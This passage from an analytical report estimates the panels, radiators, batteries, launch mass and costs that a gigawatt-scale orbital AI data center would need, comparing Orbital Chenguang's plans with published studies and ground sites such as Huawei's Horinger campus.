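Forethought would use ordinary silicon cells, as SpaceX does on its Starlink satellites. These cells cost about a hundredth as much per watt as the best space cells, but they convert only about 20 percent of the sunlight and lose about 8 percent of their output each year. An array of the latest Starlink type yields 196 watts per square meter when new. To still deliver a gigawatt after five years, the array would have to start at almost 1.6 gigawatts, which requires an area of 8.1 square kilometers.

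SpaceX's first computing satellite, AI1, has a 150-kilowatt array that produces 250 watts per square meter, according to Quartz (2026), so the array covers 600 square meters. The satellite's computers use 120 kilowatts on average. Averaging one gigawatt of computing would take about 8,300 of these satellites.

| Design | Output per square meter when new | Panels for one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal 30 percent cells | 408 watts | 2.45 km² |
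| SpaceX's AI1, scaled up | 250 watts | 5.0 km² |
| Turyshev | 300 watts | 5.6 km² |
| Forethought, Starlink-type silicon | 196 watts | 8.1 km² |

Adding Turyshev's 25 percent for the rest of the spacecraft would raise the Forethought figure to about 10 square kilometers. The original solar arrays of the International Space Station cover about 2,500 square meters, and Turyshev's gigawatt would need more than 2,000 times that area.

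### Focusing the light on fewer cells

Most satellites use gallium arsenide cells, which are efficient and resist radiation well but are expensive. A complete array costs more than 500 yuan per watt, including about 300 for the bare cells, according to a solar executive quoted in Yicai's *Chinese Solar Giants Venture Into Space Power With Lower-Cost PV Tech*. At that price, a one-gigawatt array would cost almost nine times Orbital Chenguang's total bank credit.

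The company plans to save on solar cells by concentrating sunlight with lenses or mirrors, which Chenguang-1 is testing. At tenfold concentration, each square meter of lens needs a tenth of a square meter of cell, and the cost of the bare cells falls from 300 yuan per watt to 30. The other 200 yuan or so per watt, for the frame, wiring and deployment, stays the same, and the lenses add to it. Concentration could therefore cut the price of an array by about half.

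Using lenses doesn't make the array any smaller, because they have to catch as much sunlight as a flat panel would, and they lose a little of it.

Pointing errors also matter more with a lens. A flat panel that points 10 degrees away from the sun loses only 1.5 percent of its power, but with a lens, the focused light misses the cell and most of the output is lost. For optics that focus in one direction, the theoretical limit on the error is about 6 degrees at tenfold concentration, and practical lenses usually tolerate less. The dawn-dusk orbit helps because the sun's direction changes slowly, but a very large structure bends. NSDPI warns that long solar panels are subject to greater forces, which make them oscillate. Every part of a concentrating array would have to stay aimed at the sun despite this movement.

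Under ten times the light, each square centimeter of solar cell also has to shed about ten times the heat. Hot cells are less efficient, so the builder has to spread the heat over a larger surface behind them.

Concentrators have a mixed record in space. NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, launched in 1998, ran successfully on a 2.5-kilowatt array with lenses. Boeing's first model 702 communications satellites had mirrors beside their panels, but deposits fogged the mirrors and reduced the satellites' power. The Beijing Daily article on Chenguang-1 doesn't give a concentration ratio, which would show how much cell material the design saves and how accurately it has to point.

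Cheaper cells could make the lenses unnecessary. Perovskites, crystals that manufacturers can apply as thin films, could cut costs to about a tenth, according to a brokerage estimate that Yicai cites. The Chinese manufacturer GCL planned to launch a computing satellite with perovskite panels by the end of 2026 and test it for a year.

### Eighteen minutes of shadow

Many descriptions of the dawn-dusk orbit leave out its yearly season of eclipses. SpaceX's *STARMIND* page advertises "continuous solar power", and NSDPI writes that constant sunlight removes the need for large batteries. (The cost model in the same NSDPI report assumes that satellites are in sunlight only 60 percent of the time, which is about right for an ordinary low orbit and much too low for this one.)

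A dawn-dusk orbit at this height leans about 8 degrees away from the poles, and Earth's axis is tilted by 23 degrees. Near one solstice the two angles partly cancel, and the sun stands about 75 degrees above the orbital plane. Near the other solstice they add up, and the sun stands only 58 degrees above it. A satellite at 700 kilometers needs at least 64 degrees to stay out of the shadow all the way around. Turyshev gives a standard formula for the time *t* that it spends in shadow on each orbit:

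*t* = (*T* / π) × arccos( √(1 − (*R*/*r*)²) / cos *β* )

*T* is the time for one orbit, *R* is Earth's radius, *r* is the distance from Earth's center to the satellite, and *β* is the sun's angle above the orbital plane. On the worst day, the formula gives an eclipse of about 19 minutes at 700 kilometers and 17 minutes at 800. The eclipse season lasts 10 to 12 weeks.

Engineers sometimes overlook these eclipses too. Turyshev's own table rounds the eclipse in a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 kilometers to zero, where the formula gives about 20 minutes, and the one-megawatt design includes no battery mass. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026), a design study, assumes no eclipses at 1,000 kilometers, where the formula gives 13 minutes. The eclipses disappear only at about 1,400 kilometers. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI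 Data Centers* (2025) uses an orbit at about 1,600 kilometers to avoid them. Higher orbits expose the chips to more radiation, however. Turyshev estimates that the five-year dose is two to four times as high at 1,200 kilometers as at 600.

Running one gigawatt through 18 minutes of darkness takes 300 megawatt-hours. The battery has to be larger, because draining it completely would wear it out and it loses capacity with age. With Turyshev's allowances for both, the operator would have to install about 470 megawatt-hours. Power companies routinely build batteries this size on the ground, but nobody has put one in orbit.

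The dawn-dusk orbit still puts much less demand on batteries than an ordinary low orbit. Turyshev (2026) calculates in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* that in an ordinary low orbit with 35 minutes of darkness, one megawatt of computing needs 0.73 megawatt-hours for each eclipse. That is about twice as much as in the dawn-dusk orbit at its worst. The battery also goes through about 6,000 cycles a year in an ordinary orbit, compared with roughly 1,100 in the dawn-dusk orbit.

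The panels have to recharge the battery while they run the computers. In the worst weeks, they would need to produce about 24 percent more power than the load, but Turyshev's design allows for 6 percent. To run at full power all year, the design would need 6.6 square kilometers of panels instead of 5.6.

Letting most of the computers pause in shadow would probably be cheaper. They would lose up to 18 percent of their computing time in the worst orbits but only about 3 percent over the year. Training can stop and resume, but users expect an answer at any time. A fleet spread evenly around the orbit could keep serving them, because fewer than a fifth of the satellites would be in shadow at once. A single docked center would lose all its computing for 18 minutes, about 14 times a day. If Orbital Chenguang eventually builds 16 centers and spaces them out, about three would be in shadow at any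 moment during the eclipse season.

When the computers stop, they also stop producing heat. The tethered design cools its chips with water and relies on continuous sunlight to keep the water from freezing. A thin radiator panel at 27 °C could reach the freezing point within a few minutes of losing its heat supply. The center would need a coolant that stays liquid in the cold, such as the ammonia used on the space station, or enough battery power to keep some of the computers running.

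### How much heat a radiator sheds

For a gigawatt of computing, the radiators have to shed about a gigawatt of heat. (The solar panels shed their own waste heat from their own surfaces.) The power *P* that a surface emits follows the Stefan-Boltzmann law:

*P* = *ε* × *σ* × *A* × *T*⁴

*A* is the area and *T* is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The emissivity *ε* is the fraction of a perfect emitter's radiation that the surface emits, about 0.9 for a good radiator coating. *σ* is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. At 300 kelvins, or 27 °C, each face of a panel emits 413 watts per square meter. A panel with both faces open to space sheds 827 watts per square meter, so shedding a gigawatt takes 1.2 square kilometers of panel.

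Radiators also absorb heat from direct sunlight, sunlight reflected by Earth, and Earth's infrared radiation. Forethought allows for 137 watts of absorbed heat per square meter of panel. Turyshev allows for 150 watts per square meter on each face, or 300 for a two-sided panel. The table shows how the radiator area needed for one gigawatt depends on this absorbed heat and the panel's temperature.

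| Panel temperature | No heat absorbed | 150 W/m² absorbed | 300 W/m² absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 1.21 km² | 1.48 km² | 1.90 km² |
| 330 K (57 °C) | 0.83 km² | 0.94 km² | 1.10 km² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 0.65 km² | 0.72 km² | 0.81 km² |

Forethought's allowance wrongly assumes that white paint reflects Earth's infrared as well as it reflects sunlight. The paint absorbs most of that infrared, and correcting for this would increase the area by about 8 percent at 20 °C. The total is still reasonable because the calculation also assumes that the sun shines squarely on one face, and a panel turned edge-on to the sun would avoid most of that heat.

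The cold of space barely changes these numbers. A panel at 300 kelvins would shed only about 3 percent less heat if the sky were at minus 150 °C. The 150 to 300 watts per square meter that a panel absorbs from the sun and Earth matters more, equivalent to surrounding the panel with walls at about minus 77 to minus 40 °C. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, considers it an error to count the cold as a key advantage.

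SpaceX makes a better argument, that its satellites need no chillers, cooling towers or fans and so use about a tenth as much power for cooling as data centers on the ground. That is plausible because pumps use little electricity, but the operator has to buy and launch radiators instead. An ordinary new site on Earth, with a power usage effectiveness of 1.3, uses less than a quarter of its electricity for everything besides computing, so the possible saving is smaller than some engineers suggest. *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* (2026) puts cooling at 58 percent of the energy that data centers on Earth use.

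Raising a radiator panel's temperature from 300 to 330 kelvins cuts the area it needs by almost a third, so designers want hot radiators, but the chips limit how hot the coolant can be. Modern AI chips slow down at about 83 to 85 °C, and liquid coolant typically runs 15 to 25 degrees below the chip. Forethought therefore puts the practical ceiling for the coolant at 40 to 60 °C. A heat pump could raise the panel's temperature further, as a refrigerator moves heat from its cold interior to the warmer kitchen. But the pump uses power, and Forethought doubts that it is worthwhile.

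Turyshev is more skeptical than Forethought about orbital data centers but assumes a hotter radiator, at 77 °C. That temperature is hard to reconcile with the chips' limits, as the paper partly acknowledges. The design has 2.5 square kilometers of radiating surface per gigawatt of computing, or 1.25 square kilometers of panel if both faces radiate equally well. At 57 °C, the panel would need to be about 1.7 square kilometers. Forethought gets 1.2 to 1.6 square kilometers even with cooler panels, at 20 to 40 °C, mainly because it assumes less absorbed heat and doesn't add 25 percent for the rest of the spacecraft.

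### From the chip to the panel

Under ideal conditions, a two-sided radiator panel of less than one square meter can shed the heat from an H100 chip, which produces up to 700 watts on about 8 square centimeters of silicon. Per square meter, the chip produces roughly a thousand times as much heat as the panel sheds. SpaceWar is right about this difference but wrong to conclude that radiators can't work for a cluster of such chips, because a radiator can be a thousand times larger than the chip it serves. The hard part is spreading the heat from the chip across the panel without a large drop in temperature.

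The coolant picks up the heat in a metal plate with narrow channels and carries it through pipes to the panel, where thin sheets of metal or carbon, called fins, spread it out. The temperature drops at every step, so the panel is cooler than the chip.

Faster coolant flow reduces the temperature drop. If water warms by 10 degrees as it passes the chips, a gigawatt takes about 24 tons of water per second, or 24 grams per second for each one-kilowatt card. Halving the temperature rise would require twice the flow and more than twice the pumping power. Many satellites avoid pumps by using heat pipes, sealed tubes in which a fluid evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end. Heat pipes have no moving parts and work very well over short distances, but a large data center would have to move far more heat much farther.

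The tethered design shows how much less heat a real panel may shed than an ideal one. It uses small pumps, water and graphite fins to shed about 2 kilowatts from a 2-by-3-meter panel while keeping the electronics at about 80 °C. At that rate, about 333 watts per square meter, a gigawatt would require about 3 square kilometers of panels.

Orbital Chenguang hopes to do better with flexible graphene radiators, which Chenguang-1 is also testing. A good graphene or graphite film conducts heat along its surface about seven times as well as aluminum, so a thin fin stays warm farther from the tube that feeds it. That distance grows with the square root of the conductivity, so the tubes can be about 2.7 times as far apart. The radiator then needs fewer tubes, which leaves fewer places for a leak. Graphene can't make a panel emit much more heat at a given temperature, because ordinary coatings already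 have an emissivity of about 0.9 and a perfect emitter would shed only 11 percent more.

NASA has tested related carbon-composite radiators on the ground, and they shed about seven times as much heat per kilogram as ordinary metal fins, according to Forethought. A flexible radiator is harder to build because heat has to pass from a rigid pipe into a film that bends, and a poor joint would waste the film's high conductivity. Carbon films are also dark and absorb sunlight, so they must either have a reflective coating or stay edge-on to the sun. Chenguang-1 is a small first test, since its 6 kilowatts need only about 7 square meters of ideal radiator panel at 300 kelvins.

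### Fitting the panels together

The largest radiators flown are on the space station. According to Tom's Hardware, they shed about 70 kilowatts from 422 square meters, or 166 watts per square meter. At that rate, shedding a gigawatt would take 6 square kilometers of radiators. The station's radiators shed so little heat per square meter partly because they run cold, with coolant leaving them at about minus 40 °C.

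SpaceX expects much more from AI1, which has up to 110 square meters of liquid-cooled radiator for computers that draw 150 kilowatts at their peak. Even with a clear view of space, an ideal two-sided panel of that size would have to run at about 67 °C to shed 150 kilowatts, which is above Forethought's ceiling for the coolant. At the average of 120 kilowatts, it could run at 48 °C, which is within that limit. The satellite can therefore probably run at peak power only in bursts.

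One AI1 can hold its radiator clear of its solar array, but this is harder for a docked center with several square kilometers of panels. If a radiator stands upright behind a very wide solar array, the back of the array fills almost half of the radiator's view. The back is about as warm as the radiator, so the radiator sheds little heat in that direction, and the center could need nearly twice the radiator area. Putting the radiators beyond the edge of the array would solve this, but pumps might then have to move hot liquid more than a kilometer. A long, narrow center would keep the pipes short and the view clear, but it would need longer data cables.

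*Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* suggests another option, which is to use the backs of the solar panels as radiators. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* takes this idea furthest. It proposes panels of 1 to 4 square meters, with chips between the solar cells and a radiator. Thousands of these panels would form a 16-megawatt satellite with no moving parts in its cooling system. A rough heat balance supports the idea. Each panel absorbs about 1,200 watts of sunlight per square meter, and its two faces can radiate that heat, plus some from Earth, at 60 to 65 °C, which leaves the chips about 20 degrees of margin.

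A center of this kind would spread a million cards over about 5 square kilometers, or one card every 5 square meters. The long distances would weaken the fast connections that docking is meant to provide.

Turyshev's follow-up paper divides a center into 100-kilowatt units, each with its own power and cooling, so that one failure can't spread to the rest. A gigawatt would take 10,000 units. In the earlier design, each unit would have about 560 square meters of solar panels and 250 square meters of radiating surface, similar in size to AI1.

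Dividing the radiators matters because small meteoroids and debris will puncture some of them. The expected number of punctures is proportional to the radiators' area. If each unit had a 90 percent chance of finishing its mission without a puncture, 10,000 units would suffer about 1,000 punctures. Valves would have to close off each leak before the coolant escaped. Turyshev expects about 70 unplanned repairs a year for each megawatt, across all kinds of hardware. A gigawatt would need about 190 a day, and robots would have to do nearly all of them.

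## What a gigawatt in orbit would weigh and cost

The panels and radiators have to go up on rockets, so their weight matters as much as their area. If each kilogram of spacecraft supports 100 watts of computing, a one-gigawatt system would weigh 10,000 tonnes. Xu Guoguang, chief designer of the Gravity-1 rocket, told Hu Shujuan in September 2026 that China's mainstream rockets cost about 40,000 yuan ($5,800) per kilogram to a sun-synchronous orbit at 500 kilometers. At that rate, launch alone would cost 400 billion yuan, about seven times the 57.7 billion yuan of credit that banks have offered Orbital Chenguang in principle. All of that credit would pay to launch about 1,440 tonnes, enough for 144 megawatts of computing.

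The company's actual launch price could be higher or lower. Its orbit is 200 to 300 kilometers above the one Xu described, and a rocket can carry less to that height. But a customer who fills whole rockets usually pays less per kilogram. Xia Dongkun, executive president of the rocket company Galactic Energy, told Hu that satellites of different designs pack badly together, while a customer who books a whole rocket can work with its engineers to use all the space.

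### Watts per kilogram

The figure of 100 watts per kilogram is Musk's target. Satellites already in orbit produce much less power per kilogram. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's Suncatcher project, compares the mass and power of four communications satellites. Its figures work out to about 2 watts per kilogram for Iridium, 5 for OneWeb, 27 for the first Starlink and 49 for the lightest version of the Starlink V2 mini. The Starlink figures are estimates, because SpaceX doesn't publish the satellites' power.

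The next Starlink model, the V3, may not produce more power per kilogram. Van Berkel calculates 50 watts per kilogram from a mass of 2,000 kilograms and 250 square meters of panels, assuming that each square meter produces 400 watts. Forethought gives a figure of 196 watts per square meter for Starlink's silicon cells, and at that rate the V3 would produce only about 25 watts per kilogram.

Studies of computing satellites give numbers similar to those for communications satellites, which are an imperfect guide because they carry antennas that a data center doesn't need and lack the servers and large radiators that it does. Turyshev's 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt equals 17 to 29 watts per kilogram, and the round value of 40 equals 25. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), a SemiAnalysis cost study, budgets $1.6 million to launch a satellite with 30.5 kilowatts of computing.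 At the $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram it gives for SpaceX's Falcon 9, that satellite would weigh about a tonne and provide roughly 30 watts per kilogram.

For hardware that could be built now, 25 to 50 watts per kilogram is therefore realistic, and 100 is optimistic for the 2030s. Orbital Chenguang may fall in the lower half of the 25 to 50 range because docked modules need connectors and a stiff frame. Google's engineers preferred separate satellites partly because a single huge structure would add mass.

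Launch fits within the credit only if its price in yuan per kilogram is at most 57.7 times the specific power in watts per kilogram.

| Specific power | Source of the figure | Mass of 1 GW | Launch at 40,000 yuan/kg | Launch price that fits the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 W/kg | Turyshev | 40,000 tonnes | 1,600 billion yuan | 1,440 yuan/kg ($210) |
| 37 W/kg | NSDPI | 27,000 tonnes | 1,080 billion yuan | 2,130 yuan/kg ($310) |
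| 49 W/kg | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | 20,400 tonnes | 820 billion yuan | 2,830 yuan/kg ($410) |
| 100 W/kg | Musk | 10,000 tonnes | 400 billion yuan | 5,770 yuan/kg ($840) |

Lighter spacecraft can't close the gap by themselves; the launch price also has to fall by a large factor. At today's Chinese launch price, a gigawatt would fit within the credit only at about 690 watts per kilogram. One of Nvidia's 120-kilowatt server racks weighs about 1.36 tonnes, which works out to 88 watts per kilogram without solar panels or radiators. Much of that weight is steel and copper that a satellite builder could leave out, and Forethought's cheaper cases assume mass savings of 17 and 54 percent over ground equipment. Even a 54 percent cut would leave the rack at about 190 watts per kilogram.

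### Spacecraft, cards and replacements

The computing hardware and the spacecraft add to the cost of launch. Forethought's figure of $25.6 billion for a gigawatt of computing hardware equals 176 billion yuan. For the spacecraft around it, engineer Andrew McCalip's cost model in the NSDPI report uses $22 per watt for a satellite like the Starlink V2 mini and $10 per watt as an ambitious future figure. That adds 151 billion or 69 billion yuan per gigawatt.

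The table combines these costs for four cases, in billions of yuan. The third case uses a launch cost of about $1,500 per kilogram, Forethought's figure for today, and the fourth uses $250.

| Case | Launch | Spacecraft | Computing hardware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese price now, 25 W/kg | 1,600 | 151 | 176 | 1,927 |
| Chinese price now, 100 W/kg | 400 | 151 | 176 | 727 |
| $1,500/kg, 50 W/kg | 206 | 151 | 176 | 533 |
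| $250/kg, 100 W/kg, cheap spacecraft | 17 | 69 | 176 | 262 |

The best ground-based comparison in China is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), it has 170 megawatts of computing at an estimated capital cost of $6.4 billion, chips included. That comes to about $38 billion, or 259 billion yuan, per gigawatt. The estimated cost per watt is almost the same at every stage of the site's growth, so Epoch AI probably multiplied the power by a standard cost per watt, without access to Huawei's accounts. Still, the figure is near the low end of van Berkel's range of $35 to $60 billion.

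At today's Chinese launch price, sending a gigawatt of computing into orbit would cost more than building the same capacity on the ground, even with very light spacecraft. Orbit matches the ground on cost only in the last row, which assumes that three difficult targets are all met.

Even that row makes orbit look cheaper than it is, because satellites wear out sooner than buildings. Nishball and colleagues assume 15 years for a ground facility and five for a satellite launched today. Over 15 years, the owner of a ground site would buy three sets of cards but only one building. With van Berkel's figure for running costs, about $0.9 billion a year, the total is roughly 700 billion yuan. The owner of the orbital center would pay for everything three times. That would come to about 2,180 billion yuan in the second row, three times the ground cost, and 790 billion in the last row, 12 percent more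 than the ground cost. These totals leave out interest and assume fixed prices for 15 years.

It also does not include spare cards. Each year, 3 to 6 percent of the chips in a cluster on the ground have failures that a person must fix on site, according to Nishball and colleagues. They allow for up to 5 percent spares on the ground and 20 percent in orbit, where nobody can swap a card. A million-card orbital center would therefore need 200,000 spares. Forethought instead assumes that an orbital center loses 9 percent of its computing each year, which would leave 62 percent after five years. The power and cooling for the dead cards would go unused unless the operator launched replacements.

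Old satellites also have to be brought down. At 700 to 800 kilometers, a dead satellite can stay up for decades or longer, so each one needs propellant reserved for disposal. A gigawatt of satellites with a five-year life would send 2,000 to 8,000 tonnes a year back into the atmosphere, depending on their specific power. Van Berkel cites a simulation by the US weather and ocean agency NOAA in which 10,000 tonnes burned up each year. In the simulation, the resulting aluminum oxide particles changed temperatures high in the atmosphere by about 1.5 degrees and weakened the springtime ozone hole.

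### What other estimates assume

Most estimates of the full cost of an orbital data center at current prices are three to four times the cost of one on the ground. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 chips would cost $4.1 million in orbit and $1.4 million on Earth. The gap widens to 4.4 times for each hour of one chip's work, $10.91 against $2.49, because the orbital cluster has a shorter life, needs spare chips and costs more to finance. They assume investors would want a 15 percent return on the orbital cluster and 10.3 percent on the ground one.

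Barclays published a less detailed comparison in June 2026, in a report by its analyst Brendan Lynch titled "Ashburn, then Abilene, then space". Lynch did not consider orbital data centers a likely threat to those on Earth, according to the investment blog Awesome Capital (2026). According to a Wallstreetcn headline, the bank estimated that computing in orbit would cost three times as much as on the ground and would struggle to challenge established operators within ten years. Neither source gives the launch price or mass behind this estimate. The consulting firm BCG puts the cost of orbit at 2.5 to 3 times that of the ground today and about 1.5 times in a decade.

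These ratios appear to be based on American launch prices. At Xu's price, the satellite in the SemiAnalysis study would cost about $8.3 million, six times as much as the ground version.

The model in the NSDPI report has a much wider gap: $135.6 billion in orbit and $16.6 billion on the ground over five years, excluding chips. Correcting its sunlight assumption for a dawn-dusk orbit would cut the orbital figure by about a third. With other inputs, the same model puts an orbital gigawatt at $42.4 billion, almost three times the ground cost, according to Space4Peace's *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal*. Even with these changes, both launch and the satellites themselves have to become much cheaper. In the NSDPI case, the orbital center would still cost $58.9 billion if launch cost $1 per kilogram.

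Estimates of the launch price at which computing in orbit becomes competitive with computing on the ground differ by a factor of ten, largely because they count different things. SatNews (2026) reports the estimate by the bank BNP Paribas.

| Source | Launch price needed | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas | About $300/kg | General economic viability |
| Forethought | About $250/kg | Solar power in orbit with off-grid solar power on Earth |
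| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | $200/kg | Launch cost with a ground site's electricity bill |
| Forethought | About $100/kg | Complete data centers |
| NSDPI | $30/kg | Everything except chips, with much lighter and cheaper satellites |

Supporters often quote the Suncatcher launch price of $200 per kilogram, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used it only to compare launch costs with electricity costs. They spread the cost of launching a Starlink V2 mini over five years and got $810 a year per kilowatt, which is comparable to the $570 to $3,000 that American data centers pay for electricity. The calculation leaves out the cost of building the satellite, and they say it isn't a full economic analysis. With less efficient satellites, the launch cost rises to as much as $7,500 a year per kilowatt. At Xu's price, launching even the efficient Starlink would cost about $24,000 a year per kilowatt.

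Forethought's comparison of complete data centers is more useful. Over five years, a gigawatt in orbit costs $48.2 billion with launch at $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50, compared with $36.8 to $42.5 billion on Earth. The two cheaper cases depend on lighter hardware as well as cheaper launch. At $100 per kilogram, Forethought finds orbit cheaper than Earth, while Turyshev finds it 19 to 29 percent more expensive. The Chinese launch price is about 20 to 200 times higher than the prices in these estimates.

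### A thousand flights

Xu's rocket, Gravity-1, carries about 4.2 tonnes to a sun-synchronous orbit at 500 kilometers. Launching 10,000 tonnes on it would take almost 2,400 flights. A larger rocket that carried 10 tonnes per flight would need 1,000 flights, or 4,000 if the spacecraft generated only 25 watts per kilogram.

China made 70 orbital launches in the first nine months of 2026, 19 percent more than a year earlier (ChinaTechNews, *Commercial Space Sector in China Hits Record Launch Cadence*, 2026). The pace may have risen since. Long March rockets made their 677th flight on 11 November (Xinhua, *China launches new satellite into space*, 2026) and their 683rd on 29 November (Xinhua, *China launches four new satellites into space*, 2026). Six flights in 18 days is a rate of about 120 a year, but that period is too short to show that China can sustain it.

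The company plans to launch its large centers from 2031 to 2035, so 1,000 flights would mean 200 a year. That is about twice China's launch rate in 2026, for one customer. Launches would have to continue at that pace afterward, because the satellites launched in 2031 would need replacing in 2036. Keeping a gigawatt in orbit would require launching 2,000 tonnes every year, even at 100 watts per kilogram.

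Reusable rockets are the main reason to expect more flights and lower prices. On 10 July 2026, China recovered the first stage of a Long March 10B on the rocket's first flight. Billings (2026), in *China's long march to reusable rocketry hits another milestone*, places the country alongside SpaceX and Blue Origin, which had been the only companies to develop and operate such rockets. The private company LandSpace has also recovered a first stage of its Zhuque-3, according to Hu. Galactic Energy's Pallas-1 first flew on 1 September and should attempt recoveries later, while Orienspace, the maker of Gravity-1, is preparing Gravity-2. Xu's company wants to recover its boosters at sea, since they can carry more if they don't have to fly back to shore.

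The company has to inspect, refurbish and refly a recovered stage many times before the launch price falls. The Long March 10B also throws away its second stage on every flight (Williams, 2026, *China Successfully Tests Reusable Long March-10B*).

Forethought estimates that flying the booster of SpaceX's Starship ten times cuts the launch cost from about $475 to $228 per kilogram, and that reusing the upper stage as well cuts it to $93. If booster reuse also halved the Chinese price, a kilogram would still cost 20,000 yuan, more than three times what the credit could cover at 100 watts per kilogram. Even at the $1,500 per kilogram that Forethought gives for launch today, launching a gigawatt would cost 103 billion yuan, almost twice the credit. The company probably needs a fully reusable rocket, a very large one, or both.

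The Long March 9 is the obvious candidate and should lift 150 tonnes to low Earth orbit. Carrying 10,000 tonnes there would take about 70 fully loaded flights, and reaching the higher dawn-dusk orbit would take somewhat more. Forethought expects the rocket to fly no earlier than 2030 to 2033. New rockets usually take several years to reach a high flight rate, so one that first flew in 2033 could launch little of a center due in 2035.

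Other customers want the same rockets, and Xia described the market to Hu as having "more satellites than rockets" (星多箭少). China's two big internet constellations, GW and Qianfan, are each planned to have more than 10,000 satellites, and they rely heavily on private launch companies, according to ChinaTechNews. On 9 November, a Long March 12 launched the 29th group of low-orbit internet satellites (Yang, 2026, *China launches new internet satellite group*). These customers can't easily wait, because international rules set deadlines for filling a constellation that has reserved radio frequencies.

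In the long run, the competition could help Orbital Chenguang by paying for factories, launch pads and practice. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues find that SpaceX's price fell about 20 percent each time the total mass it had launched doubled. At that rate, cutting the price from 40,000 to 5,770 yuan would take almost nine doublings, or about 400 times the mass launched so far, so China's ordinary growth in launches won't be enough by itself. A new type of rocket can lower prices much faster, as Falcon Heavy did for SpaceX.

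### Chips before power

The case for orbit is strongest where chips are plentiful and electricity is short. In the main scenario of the study by Nishball and colleagues, orbital data centers reach cost parity with ground ones around 2040. In a faster scenario named after Musk, they come close to parity by the early 2030s, because the growth of ground data centers peaks in 2028 while chip production keeps rising. Nishball and colleagues consider chips a tighter limit than electricity for the next few years, even outside China, and moving data centers to orbit would not ease that shortage.

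China's situation is nearly the opposite of the Musk scenario. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes the country's huge power buildout as a way to narrow the AI gap with the United States. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, an Epoch AI analysis (Cottier and Bye, 2026), reports that Huawei draws on abundant energy for its data centers, while US export controls limit the performance and efficiency of its chips.

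Measurements of cooling equipment in satellite images suggest that four buildings at Horinger, three of which were running, can support 286 megawatts of computing. These contain about 113,000 Huawei Ascend chips, equivalent in computing capacity to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centers in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

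Orbital Chenguang would need far more chips than that. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye, so a single million-card center would need more than all of them. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that demand in China already exceeds supply and that Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces about 4% as much total computing capacity as Nvidia.

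Less efficient chips are also a bigger handicap in orbit than on the ground, where Huawei can make up for them with cheap electricity. Each extra watt in orbit needs more panels, radiators and launches. At 100 watts per kilogram and Xu's price, a kilowatt costs 400,000 yuan to launch. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, and the B300 cluster in the SemiAnalysis study uses about 0.8, so a Chinese operator would have to launch almost three times as much power for the same work. With Horinger's hardware, one gigawatt would run about 665,000 cards, two thirds of the million in the plan.

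The backers' best reply is that the large centers are for the 2030s, when chips may be less scarce. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, to fall from 73 times Huawei's in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia's computing per gigabyte of that memory to rise from almost 3 times Huawei's to 9 times over the same period. China will therefore probably have many more chips by 2035, but they may still be less efficient than American ones, which is a serious drawback in orbit.

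The customers could also be in countries that lack power, which answers the objection about China's electricity better than anything about the Chinese market does. Song Bingchen of the rival Space String constellation told Hu that ground data centers in developed countries are under more pressure, which makes it easier to test the business there. Space String plans to approach developed markets first, then the Middle East and Central Asia, and then China. Orbital Chenguang also wants to serve users around the world.

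Abroad, Orbital Chenguang would compete with SpaceX, which has much cheaper launches and access to better chips. Some governments might pay extra to avoid an American supplier, and BCG sees processing data that must never cross national borders as one of the uses that would justify the cost of orbit. But a country with that concern might not want a Chinese operator either, unless it could own the satellite. The company's most promising foreign customers may therefore be countries that are short of power, can't buy enough American computing and trust a Chinese supplier.

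## What Chenguang-1 and other computing satellites have shown

Chenguang-1 is the only part of Orbital Chenguang's plan that has flown. Its operators finished their planned tests within about four months of launch, but they have published ratings and few measurements for its most important parts. Other organizations have had computers in orbit for longer or on more satellites, and their results fill some of the gaps, mainly in software and networking.

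### A shared ride from Jiuquan

Chenguang-1 launched at 07:33 Beijing time on 24 July 2026, about half a year behind the schedule that Tang reported in November 2025. CAS Space's Lijian-1 rocket, also called Kinetica-1, carried it and four other satellites into orbit from the Dongfeng commercial launch zone near Jiuquan, in northwestern China.

Orbital Chenguang did the overall design and the satellite company Spacety (天仪) built the spacecraft, according to Fu Yifei (2026), in *力箭一号“一箭5星”发射成功*. Spacety's role explains why the satellite has a second name in launch records. Ma Shuaisha and Li Xinyuan (2026), in *我国成功发射天仪48星等5颗卫星*, list the same four companions but call the fifth satellite Tianyi-48, so it must be the same spacecraft as Chenguang-1. Hu Shujuan's *力箭一号遥十五发射成功，具身智能模型上天了* (2026) gives Orbital Chenguang as the satellite's user (用户), which in launch reports usually means the customer.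 This makes it more likely that the company owns the satellite, rather than its parent institute, but it doesn't settle legal ownership.

Chenguang-1 weighs about 400 kilograms. The company wants 1,000 POPS by the end of 2027, and 40 copies of the satellite would be enough to provide that. Together they would weigh about 16 tonnes, roughly the total that Lijian-1 has put into orbit in 15 flights.

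### What each part was meant to settle

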